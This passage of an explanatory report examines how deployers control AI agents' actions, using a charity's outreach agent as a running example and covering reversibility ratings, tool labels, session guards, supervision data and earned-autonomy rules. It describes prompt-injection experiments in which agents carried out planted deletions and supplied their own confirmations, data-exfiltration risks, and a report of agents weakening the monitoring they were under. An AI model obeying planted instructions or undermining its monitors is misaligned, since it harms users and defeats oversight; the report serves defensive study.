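A deployer can also change the action itself. Safin and Balta (2026), writing about public bodies and other regulated organisations in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. The outreach manager's approval may make a bad mailing less likely, but it does not make the mailing easier to recall.

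Safin and Balta combine the five user roles of Feng and colleagues with five levels of agency. An agent at the lowest level can only work with the text it receives. A Level 4 agent can make external changes that are easy to undo, such as creating a draft record, and a Level 5 agent can make ones that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. They also describe six tactics for adjusting an agent's autonomy or agency.

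| Tactic | How it works | At the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The agent always pauses at a fixed step | Staff approve every mailing |
| Escalation | The agent pauses when it is unsure or outside its remit | It refers an angry comment to the manager |
| Delegation | Another agent takes over part of a person's work | A second agent summarises news stories |
| Tool provisioning | The deployer adds or removes a tool | The agent loses access to the mailing list |
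| Tool fencing | The tool rejects requests outside set limits | The advertising tool refuses to spend over $50 a day |
| Write staging | The agent makes a draft, which takes effect only when someone commits it | A deleted record stays in a pending folder |

Fencing is more dependable than an instruction in the agent's prompt because the tool enforces the limit whatever the model does. Write staging keeps an otherwise irreversible change reversible until someone commits it, and holding an email for a period before sending it has a similar effect. Escalation is weaker because it relies on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty.

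In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public body uses an agent to classify incoming documents and email them to the responsible unit. The designers blocked it from making other changes to the records system. They considered having an expert approve every email, but dropped this checkpoint as the classifier became more accurate. The agent now refers only low-confidence cases to an expert. Safin and Balta treat these emails as reversible because the person who receives a misdirected document can correct the error. This is reasonable while the recipients are colleagues, but sending a document to the wrong member of the public would be a disclosure. The example shows how to combine the tactics, but Safin and Balta give no error rates to judge how well the combination works.

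### How reliable the ratings are

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4, the irreversible class. These figures are for available tools, and agents may use the irreversible ones much less often than the rest.

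The ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, but those ratings matched the registry on only 75 tools. For 139 of the 148, Sufi approved an AI's suggestions in batches. A coauthor working this way is not an independent reviewer, as the paper acknowledges, so the match rate does not measure accuracy.

Sufi agreed with most of the R0 and R4 ratings in the sample, but with only one of the 31 R1 ratings, and judged the other 30 tools harder to undo. Under R1, an agent may change something first and tell people afterwards, so a deployer should check those ratings most carefully. The software followed its rules in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks don't show whether the rules are right.

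### The labels that tools carry

The labels that tools already have do not reliably spare a deployer this work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the maker of a tool attach four yes-or-no labels: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. The MCP project explained in a March 2026 blog post that applications should assume the worst about an unlabelled tool. They should also distrust labels from a source they have no reason to trust, because a server can label a tool read-only and then delete files with it.

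Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes and compared the result with the ratings in their own registry. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools, with the labels giving a higher class for 85 and a lower class for 33. Some mismatch was inevitable because none of the labels can express that compensation is possible. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the gate refers the action to a person. If the gate used the labels instead of the registry, it would stop 41 of these tools and let the other 20 through. The registry is itself a draft, so either side could be wrong in a given case.

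Many tools have no labels. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the labels of 98,291 tools in July 2026 and found that 26% had none. The share rose to 47% when they excluded one very large publisher. Only 3.1% of all the tools declared a destructive operation.

Applications often ignore the labels. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether anything makes an agent wait for a person's approval before it takes a destructive action. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. Of 25 popular open-source applications that run agents, 16 had no approval step by default. When they paired sampled destructive tools with these applications, 60.7% of the pairs let the action run without a person's approval. Some toolmakers had left confirmation to the application, while developers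 of the underlying software kits had left it to the application's builders.

Yao and colleagues also tested the danger directly by asking agents to delete one note from a list that contained a planted instruction to delete another. Four of five low-cost models carried out the planted deletion in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. Some versions of the deletion tool required a confirmation but accepted it from the model. Even when the planted text did not mention the confirmation, the models supplied it in 127 of 169 attempts, so an approval gate has to require confirmation from outside the model.

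If every application asked before using any tool not labelled safe, the share of unapproved pairs would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. However, among tools that only looked destructive, the share of pairs in which the application or tool asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Labels could therefore prevent much of the danger now, but they are too crude to do so without tiring users with needless questions. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol project listed five open proposals for new labels or related features, and the protocol's list of changes for July included none of them.

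### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

Even perfect ratings of single actions could miss the actions' combined effects. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of agent security, notes that each tool call may look harmless while the whole sequence is unsafe.

This can happen without an attacker. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. It books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, and both bookings succeed. The agent then cancels the hotel because the total is over budget, but the flight is non-refundable. Likewise, if the charity requires approval for any email to more than 100 people, the agent could reach all 5,000 supporters without asking by sending 50 emails to 100 people each.

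Running totals would catch the mailings, and checking both prices before paying for either booking would have prevented the wasted flight. The order of the steps also matters. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit later corrections. If the charity's agent announces a venue before booking it, news of a later change will not reach everyone who read the announcement.

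Attackers can exploit sequences of actions. The software developer Simon Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent can see private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Someone who plants an instruction in the content can make such an agent send the data out. The charity's agent has all three abilities, because it can see supporter records, read strangers' comments and send email. The MCP project's post concludes that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on what else the agent can use in the same session.

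Supporters of action-by-action control reply that the rules can take account of what the agent has already done. In Waghmare and Sufi's session guard, once an agent has read data, any later action that could send data out becomes R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi tested the guard on 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two sets of benchmark tasks. Of these runs, 949 contained hostile instructions planted as part of the benchmark. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and they could link 29 of those successes to a particular action. They then worked out when the agent would have had to stop and ask a person under different rules.

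| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 runs without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Separate reading from writing | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard stopped 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and made only nine more requests in the runs without attacks. It stopped those 11 because it assumes that fetching a web page may leak data. This assumption is sensible, since the address an agent requests can contain stolen information. When Waghmare and Sufi treated fetching a page as ordinary reading, the guard stopped 18 attack actions, the same number as the read/write rule. The result is good evidence for watching web requests, but it does not show that the guard would stop every attack.

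The number of requests is a problem under both rules, even though the difference between them is small. Each would trigger about 1.6 requests per run. Under the guard, only 119 of 770 attack-free runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. A replay also cannot show whether people would have answered the requests correctly.

Willison (2025) describes a simpler session rule proposed by Tim Kellogg. The deployer marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, then configures the agent to avoid mixing red and blue tools. The charity's agent could hardly do its job under this rule, because it reads comments and publishes replies. The charity could split the work between an agent that reads comments but cannot post or send email and another that publishes only text that staff have checked.

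Session rules resolve much of the objection, but they also suggest that people who prefer to rate the whole agent are partly right. Under these rules, how freely the agent may send email depends on everything else it can read and do, so the charity cannot decide this by looking at email alone.

### Reversible actions that still do harm

Suppose the agent wrongly deletes 300 supporter records on the morning of the winter appeal. Staff fully restore the records that evening, but those 300 people did not receive the appeal. Arun accepts that reversing an action may not repair the harm it caused. Waghmare and Sufi also note that an action in R2 can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

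Correcting an agent's action also doesn't always undo other people's reactions to it. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. Something similar could happen in Safin and Balta's other example, a system that matches applicants to public funding, where an agent writes the eligibility rules and nobody approves each one. Staff could correct a faulty rule in minutes, but an applicant who missed a deadline because of it would still have lost the chance.

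Undoing an action can also cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent edits a file, a colleague edits it afterwards, and someone then restores the original. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A method that merges the versions kept that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file alone when both had changed the same line. In another test, deleting a database table that an agent had created made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but also erased a row added later.

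The usual reply is that the grid already covers consequences separately, so a reversible action with serious consequences still gets limits on its scale and a way to detect mistakes. The charity could cap deletions at ten records a day and ban them in the week of an appeal. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) offers another safeguard, a system that works out the steps needed to undo an action and shows them before anyone approves the action. A manager could then see that the recovery plan relies on a contractor who is on holiday. Both safeguards still depend on someone noticing the mistake before the backup expires.

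## The view that agents should run under watch and earn more freedom

Some developers and researchers think the person's main job should be to notice the agent's mistakes. The agent acts without asking, a person watches and interrupts when it matters, and the deployer gives the agent more freedom as it builds a good record. At the charity, the outreach manager would stop approving every reply to a comment. She would follow what the agent did, step in when a reply looked wrong, and let it take on more after some months of good work.

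The main argument is that people cannot approve every step in a long chain of actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A user who had to approve them all would have little time for other work and would probably stop reading the requests. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, said following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

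Watching also lets people concentrate on the larger decisions. In the Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The charity's manager could likewise choose the aim and audience of the winter appeal and leave the agent to write and schedule it. This division is riskier for outreach than for code, because the agent would choose the wording of each post, and a badly worded post can do harm as soon as it appears.

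A deployer also knows much less about an agent on its first day than after six months. Permissions fixed at the start don't reflect what the deployer has learned since, whether the agent has done better or worse than expected.

### Oversight and interruptibility in the Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research, takes a similar position. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and followed a meeting in Singapore in May. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including human oversight and interruptibility.

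Under the human oversight principle, people make decisions at set points, since nobody can approve every action in a long chain. Deployers choose these points according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They can combine approval gates, live monitoring, batch review of actions, and oversight assisted by other AI systems. If an agent proves reliable, they can relax the approval requirements, so that it gains autonomy by earning it rather than by default. A charity following this principle could let its agent answer comments under watch but still approve every mailing.

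Under the interruptibility principle, people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the controls. Developers should therefore put the controls in the system that runs the agent, outside the agent's reasoning. The controls should let a person redirect the agent without abandoning the job, and offer graded responses, from slowing or pausing the agent to isolating it and shutting it down. In 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they were under.

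Reversal is the hardest of these demands to meet online. The companion report makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for undoing its effects, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. They can undo changes to the charity's supporter records, but they cannot recall emails already sent, even if a stop command works, and it may not.

### How people supervise a coding agent

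Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined whether people actually watch and interrupt agents, using two sources of data. The first was Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions and measure how long the agent worked and when people stepped in. Some analyses covered 500,000 sessions. The second was Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build agents on its models. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from it, each a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. This sample covers many kinds of agent but shows each action in isolation. Claude did most of the classifying, including rating how complex or risky each action was.

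A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

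Experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. Among its own staff, however, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

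These figures fit the view that people can supervise without approving everything, but there are other explanations. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may just have changed a setting that annoyed them. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions and those who gave up may also have differed from the start.

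Supervision was also less common on harder tasks. In the API sample, a person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### What 0.8% means

Anthropic classed 0.8% of the 998,481 sampled tool calls, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that made 500 tool calls a day would take four irreversible actions a day.

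The charity's agent would probably exceed this rate because its job is to post and send email, while nearly half of the sampled calls are for software engineering, much of which is editing files. The rate also doesn't reflect scale, since a message to one customer and a mailing to 5,000 supporters each count as one action.

The figure cannot be compared with the share of irreversible tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, because they counted available tools rather than uses and defined irreversibility differently. Anthropic also could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

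### Newer figures

For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to make public. The table compares their September figures for Claude Code with those in Anthropic's February study.

| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
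| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% for new users, around 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much code the agent wrote |
| Agent's requests for clarification | More frequent than users' interruptions | 3.0% to 3.2% of turns |

The developers in the newer study are early adopters who chose to share their work, so differences between the columns may reflect the users as much as the passage of time. Within the newer data, developers delegated more over time. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code (code the developer saved to the project) rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

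Users also corrected the agent, reported failures or rejected its work after about 46% of prompts, usually once it had finished a turn. Developers can wait until then because they can still discard the code. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into commits. If the charity's agent published directly, the post would already be public by the time someone corrected it at the end of a turn.

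Flaws got through even with this amount of supervision. According to Baumann and colleagues, commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. The agents and the people may have been doing different work, so the gap does not measure the effect of supervision alone.

Many people also switch the checks off or leave them to software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported in August that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The company then made automated review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.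 After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Even after improvements, the classifier missed 7% of a set of attacks that outside testers designed to defeat it. Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate in ordinary use, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Agents that pause themselves

An agent that recognises its own uncertainty can ask for help before it acts, so a person does not have to notice the problem first. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice of approaches. It stopped to get approval or confirmation before an action in only 11% of cases. Most of the pauses therefore seem to have helped Claude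 do the job properly, but this doesn't show that it stops before doing harm.

Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code asked questions less often than people interrupted it, the opposite of Anthropic's results. The difference surprised them, and they did not explain it. A deployer can treat an agent's pauses as an extra safeguard, but shouldn't rely on them for irreversible actions.

Researchers are trying to time interventions better. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with a browser agent on 400 tasks on the open web. They trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user was about to step in, so that the agent could ask first. Training improved the accuracy of these predictions by more than 60%. In a later user study, participants rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful.

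However, the models learn when people step in, which may not be when they should. If every participant overlooked a misleading sentence, the agent would learn to continue past it. Guo and colleagues also left out users who rarely intervened, although a well-timed question might help them most.

### Whether people interrupt in time

Anthropic's study counts interruptions but does not show whether they came in time. It counts stopping a bad command before it runs the same as noticing the damage 20 minutes later, and it misses mistakes that nobody notices. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. People most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). To judge whether supervision prevents harm, researchers would also have to record when each harmful action happened and how long it stayed reversible.

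The browser study provides a little evidence from outside coding. One group of participants rarely intervened, usually did so late in the sequence of steps, and then tended to finish the task themselves. Their interventions may still have come in time to prevent harm. About 58% of the tasks that participants chose for themselves involved looking up information, where correcting the agent late does little harm.

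Anthropic's study also cannot show that programmers' habits carry over to posting or email. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. The charity's manager has no way to test a reply to a grieving supporter. She would also have to keep watching through long periods when nothing went wrong, and people's attention tends to drift during such periods.

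### What record would justify more freedom

Deployers can at least agree on what evidence they need before they see the results. The software company GitLab advises organisations to choose a success rate and the number of cases it must cover before letting an agent do a step with less oversight. Once the agent meets that standard, reviewers should regularly ask why its autonomy has not widened. Asking this is sensible for routine replies, but it would put unhelpful pressure on a director who had good reasons to keep approving mailings.

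Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose exact rules. An agent has a separate tier for each skill. It starts by observing, then writes drafts in a sandbox, then produces work that a person must approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring. For each batch of outputs, the deployer calculates the correction rate, which is the number of outputs that needed correcting divided by the total. After the observation stage, the agent can move up a tier if it meets these conditions:

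- Its correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier.
- The rate is no higher than a set limit.
- Enough of its outputs pass an automatic quality test, if a validated one exists.
- A person authorises the promotion.

The software moves a skill down a tier at once, without authorisation, if the correction rate rises too far or the agent meets work too different from what it has seen before.

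The separate tiers are valuable because a hundred good thank-you notes are poor evidence that an agent can handle a newspaper's accusation. Under the first condition, however, an agent that never needed correcting could not be promoted, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. The correction rate also gives a misplaced comma and a false accusation the same weight, so the charity would need a separate, much stricter limit for serious errors.

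A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to find out. If the reviewer catches half of the planted errors, and these resemble the agent's real ones, the agent has probably made about twice as many errors as the reviewer has corrected. Their trial used a language model to judge the quality of answers to 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. It did not test whether agents promoted under the rules later behave well.

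*Soei* (2026) proposes requiring different evidence from coding agents at each level of autonomy. Before an agent can hand back work without step-by-step approval, software must verify each claim the agent makes about that work or flag the claim for a person. An agent that releases software unattended also needs a signed record of where each output came from and a log that people can replay. It automatically loses that level of autonomy if its results in repeated tests or live use get worse.

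An agent's record may look good largely because a person corrected its work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends that reliability requirements rise with autonomy, because a person who reviews outputs can catch errors. Suppose the manager corrected five serious errors in 200 drafts, and all 200 of the charity's published posts were accurate. Without her, those five errors would have been published, so the posts make the agent look more reliable than it is. A deployer considering more autonomy should therefore judge the agent by what it would have done without help.

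### Rare failures and the rule of three

A clean record is weak evidence about failures that are rare and severe. Suppose each action has the same probability *p* of a serious failure, and the actions are independent. The probability of *n* actions in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

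(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. So if there were no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

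| Clean record | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 52 weekly mailings | About 1 in 17 |
| 300 replies to comments | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 posts | 1 in 1,000 |

After a year of faultless weekly mailings, the charity therefore still cannot rule out a serious failure in one mailing out of 17, or about three a year. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 clean mailings, or nearly 58 years. The 300 replies are more useful because they lower the bound to one in 100. If the worst likely error is a wrong opening time, the charity may accept that rate and let the agent answer such questions alone, but the same rate would be unacceptable for posts that accuse someone of fraud.

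Even these bounds are optimistic, because an agent's actions are rarely independent. Twenty posts based on one misread news story may all be wrong for the same reason, and a mailing to 5,000 people is closer to one trial than to 5,000. Attackers make the problem worse, because handling 3,000 ordinary comments correctly doesn't show how an agent would handle one that contains a planted instruction.

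The charity could collect evidence faster by running the agent on thousands of simulated comments, including hostile ones, without publishing its replies. This would find many common faults before they reached anyone. But the bound would then apply only to the simulated conditions, and the agent might meet something on the open web that nobody had thought to simulate.

### When an old record no longer applies

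The rule of three also assumes that the agent and its work stay the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists changes that can make an earlier permission out of date. The deployer may switch to a new model or add a tool, the agent may hand work to another agent, or text from a web page may enter its memory and influence its behaviour. The task can also change while the agent stays the same, as when it moves from drafting a message to sending it. After such a change, some or all of the old trials may no longer count towards *n*.

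The proposed remedy has two parts. First, a deployer who gives an agent permission to act also specifies which changes leave that permission in force. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's next action looks harmless. Second, the deployer sets a ceiling, *B*, which is the largest set of effects the agent may be allowed to have. If *P* is the set of effects that the agent's record would justify, the agent is allowed only the effects in both sets, *P* ∩ *B*. A good record can therefore give the agent more freedom within the ceiling, but only the deployer can raise the ceiling, by granting a new permission.

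Zhang and Zhang insist on a fixed ceiling partly because an agent often produces the evidence in its own favour, such as test results and logs of completed tasks. An agent under an attacker's influence could produce a good record to gain more power. A record of finished work also mostly measures competence, which is different from resistance to attack.

The charity's director could set a ceiling that allows small advertisements and replies to comments but no mailing without consent. After 300 good replies the agent might answer routine questions alone, but no number of good replies would let it email supporters without consent. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot exceed its ceiling if a monitor outside its control checks every action and correctly identifies the action's possible effects. The proof does not cover whether a permitted action is a good one. A cruel reply to a supporter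 would still be permitted, and someone would have to notice it.

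## The view that people should decide every consequential step

On this view, an agent may research, draft and recommend, but a person decides whether to do anything that could affect other people, spend money or destroy records. If the charity's outreach manager had to approve every reply, for example, she would see a cruel one before the supporter did. An approver doesn't have to be as quick as someone watching the agent work, because the agent waits for approval.

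### Risk and ceded control

Four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face make a well-known argument for keeping people in control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people increase as users cede more control. The paper ranks agents by how much the AI model controls what a program does.

| Type of agent | What the model decides | What people still decide |
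|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything |
| Router | When a function runs | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, since it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

The charity's agent is a multi-step agent. Staff chose its tools, but it decides when to use them.

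Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about the benefits and harms of agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news stories. They sorted these under 14 values, such as accuracy and truthfulness, and considered how greater autonomy affects each one. Some risks exist at every level of autonomy because they come from the underlying model, which may state falsehoods. For other values, autonomy brings both benefits and risks. For example, a more autonomous agent can save its user more time, but a chain of its errors can take a long time to fix. For privacy, safety and security, they conclude that greater autonomy only increases the risk.

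Several of the examples given by Mitchell and colleagues would worry a charity. An agent with access to private conversations and a social media account could publish intimate details without anyone's consent, and one connected to a bank account could drain it. Errors also compound, because a multi-step agent may act several times on a fact it got wrong, whereas a simple processor would just display a wrong sentence. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is usually right.

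Mitchell and colleagues see many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

Their proposed ban is narrower than the view in this section, covering only agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They would permit semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control, and call for reliable overrides, clear limits on what agents may do, and ways to verify that agents stay within those limits. Under their proposal, the charity could keep its agent without approving every post. Supporters of the stricter view extend this reasoning, arguing that if each transfer of control adds risk, people should keep control of the steps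 where a mistake would hurt someone.

The argument has two weaknesses. It shows whether each risk rises or falls, but not by how much, so the charity cannot tell whether approving half of the replies would be much more dangerous than approving all of them. The scale also ranks agents by how they work, although the harm depends on what they can reach. An agent that writes and runs code may do no damage if it is confined to a sealed test environment. An agent that cannot write code can still send a cruel email to 5,000 people.

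### Answering for a decision

Another argument for human approval is accountability, and it would hold even if agents made fewer mistakes than people. If an agent writes a post that falsely accuses a landlord of fraud, the landlord deserves an explanation from someone who chose to publish it, and nobody can discipline or sue an agent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this idea more exact by setting two conditions for human control. The system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and it must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. If the manager reads the accusation, checks the story and approves the post, her approval meets the second condition. If she approves the post without reading it, the charity can blame her, but the condition is not met because nobody understood the decision.

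An organisation therefore has to give its overseers more than an override button. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, overseers must know that they may override the system, and their training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong. They need information about its confidence and limits when they decide, and overriding it must not harm their careers. A director who judged the manager by how many replies went out each day would break the last condition.

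The argument from responsibility doesn't prove that a person must approve each action. The charity's director could answer for the agent's routine replies because she chose its limits and authorised it to work within them, much as an editor answers for a newspaper without reading every line. This reasoning is less convincing for a serious accusation against the landlord, who could fairly complain that nobody at the charity had considered his case.

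### What Article 14 requires

European law requires human oversight of some AI systems, which the EU's AI Act calls high-risk. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider is broadly the company that develops a system or puts it on the market. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

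- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. An overseer who watches the system and can stop it might be enough, depending on the risk. The article comes closest to requiring approval for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

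The clause on automation bias may be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn the charity's manager that she may start trusting the agent too much, but the charity decides how many requests she has to answer in a morning.

### Whether an online agent is covered

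The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the general rules for AI systems and models apply to agents, and that extra duties apply only to those classified as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under listed EU laws. The second is to have a specific listed use in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list of uses is exhaustive and doesn't include writing to supporters or advertising a winter appeal, so Article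 14 would not normally apply to the charity's agent.

That could change if the agent does political work. The list includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, and the European Commission mentions advocacy groups as likely users. An agent built to persuade supporters to vote for a housing measure would probably count. Under the draft, a system that only writes campaign material for people to review and send would not.

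A system's risk class depends on the purpose its provider states. If a provider sells an agent for every kind of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the whole product may count as high-risk. A deployer can also take on a provider's duties by changing the purpose, as the charity might if it set its outreach agent to screen job applicants. Adding an approval gate would not make such a system low-risk, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The guidelines are a draft and are not binding.

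Article 14 does not apply yet, even to high-risk systems. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the eight areas and a year later for products. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Act's transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate content could affect the charity much sooner, because they have a separate starting date of 2 August 2026.

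### How often people catch a bad request

Approval protects people only if the approver notices what is wrong. Three experiments in 2026 tested this by mixing bad requests with legitimate ones.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The company published the results when it made automatic review the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison.

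In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Twenty of them saw an ordinary prompt that briefly described the action.

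| Experiment | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |

The tasks and participants differed, so the rows don't form a ranking. Anthropic's testers had the least reason to care, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. But as in ordinary use, the dangerous requests in their experiment were rare and hidden among routine ones.

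Yan's results are the most relevant to the charity because they come from everyday tasks. Seven of the 34 people allowed the agent to announce publicly that the user was travelling, and 12 allowed it to permanently delete an old timesheet. Thirty approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might have welcomed. "Overreach" in this study means an action outside the task, so some of the approvals may have been deliberate.

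### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is one explanation for these results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Approval prompts also make correction the harder option, because approving takes one click while refusing usually means working out what the agent should have done.

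The size of the effect varies widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made their own identification before seeing advice, and the study counted a switch to incorrect AI advice as automation bias. The rates were only 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Making a judgement before seeing the advice may have kept them low. The charity's manager would see the agent's finished reply first, which makes it harder to think of a better one.

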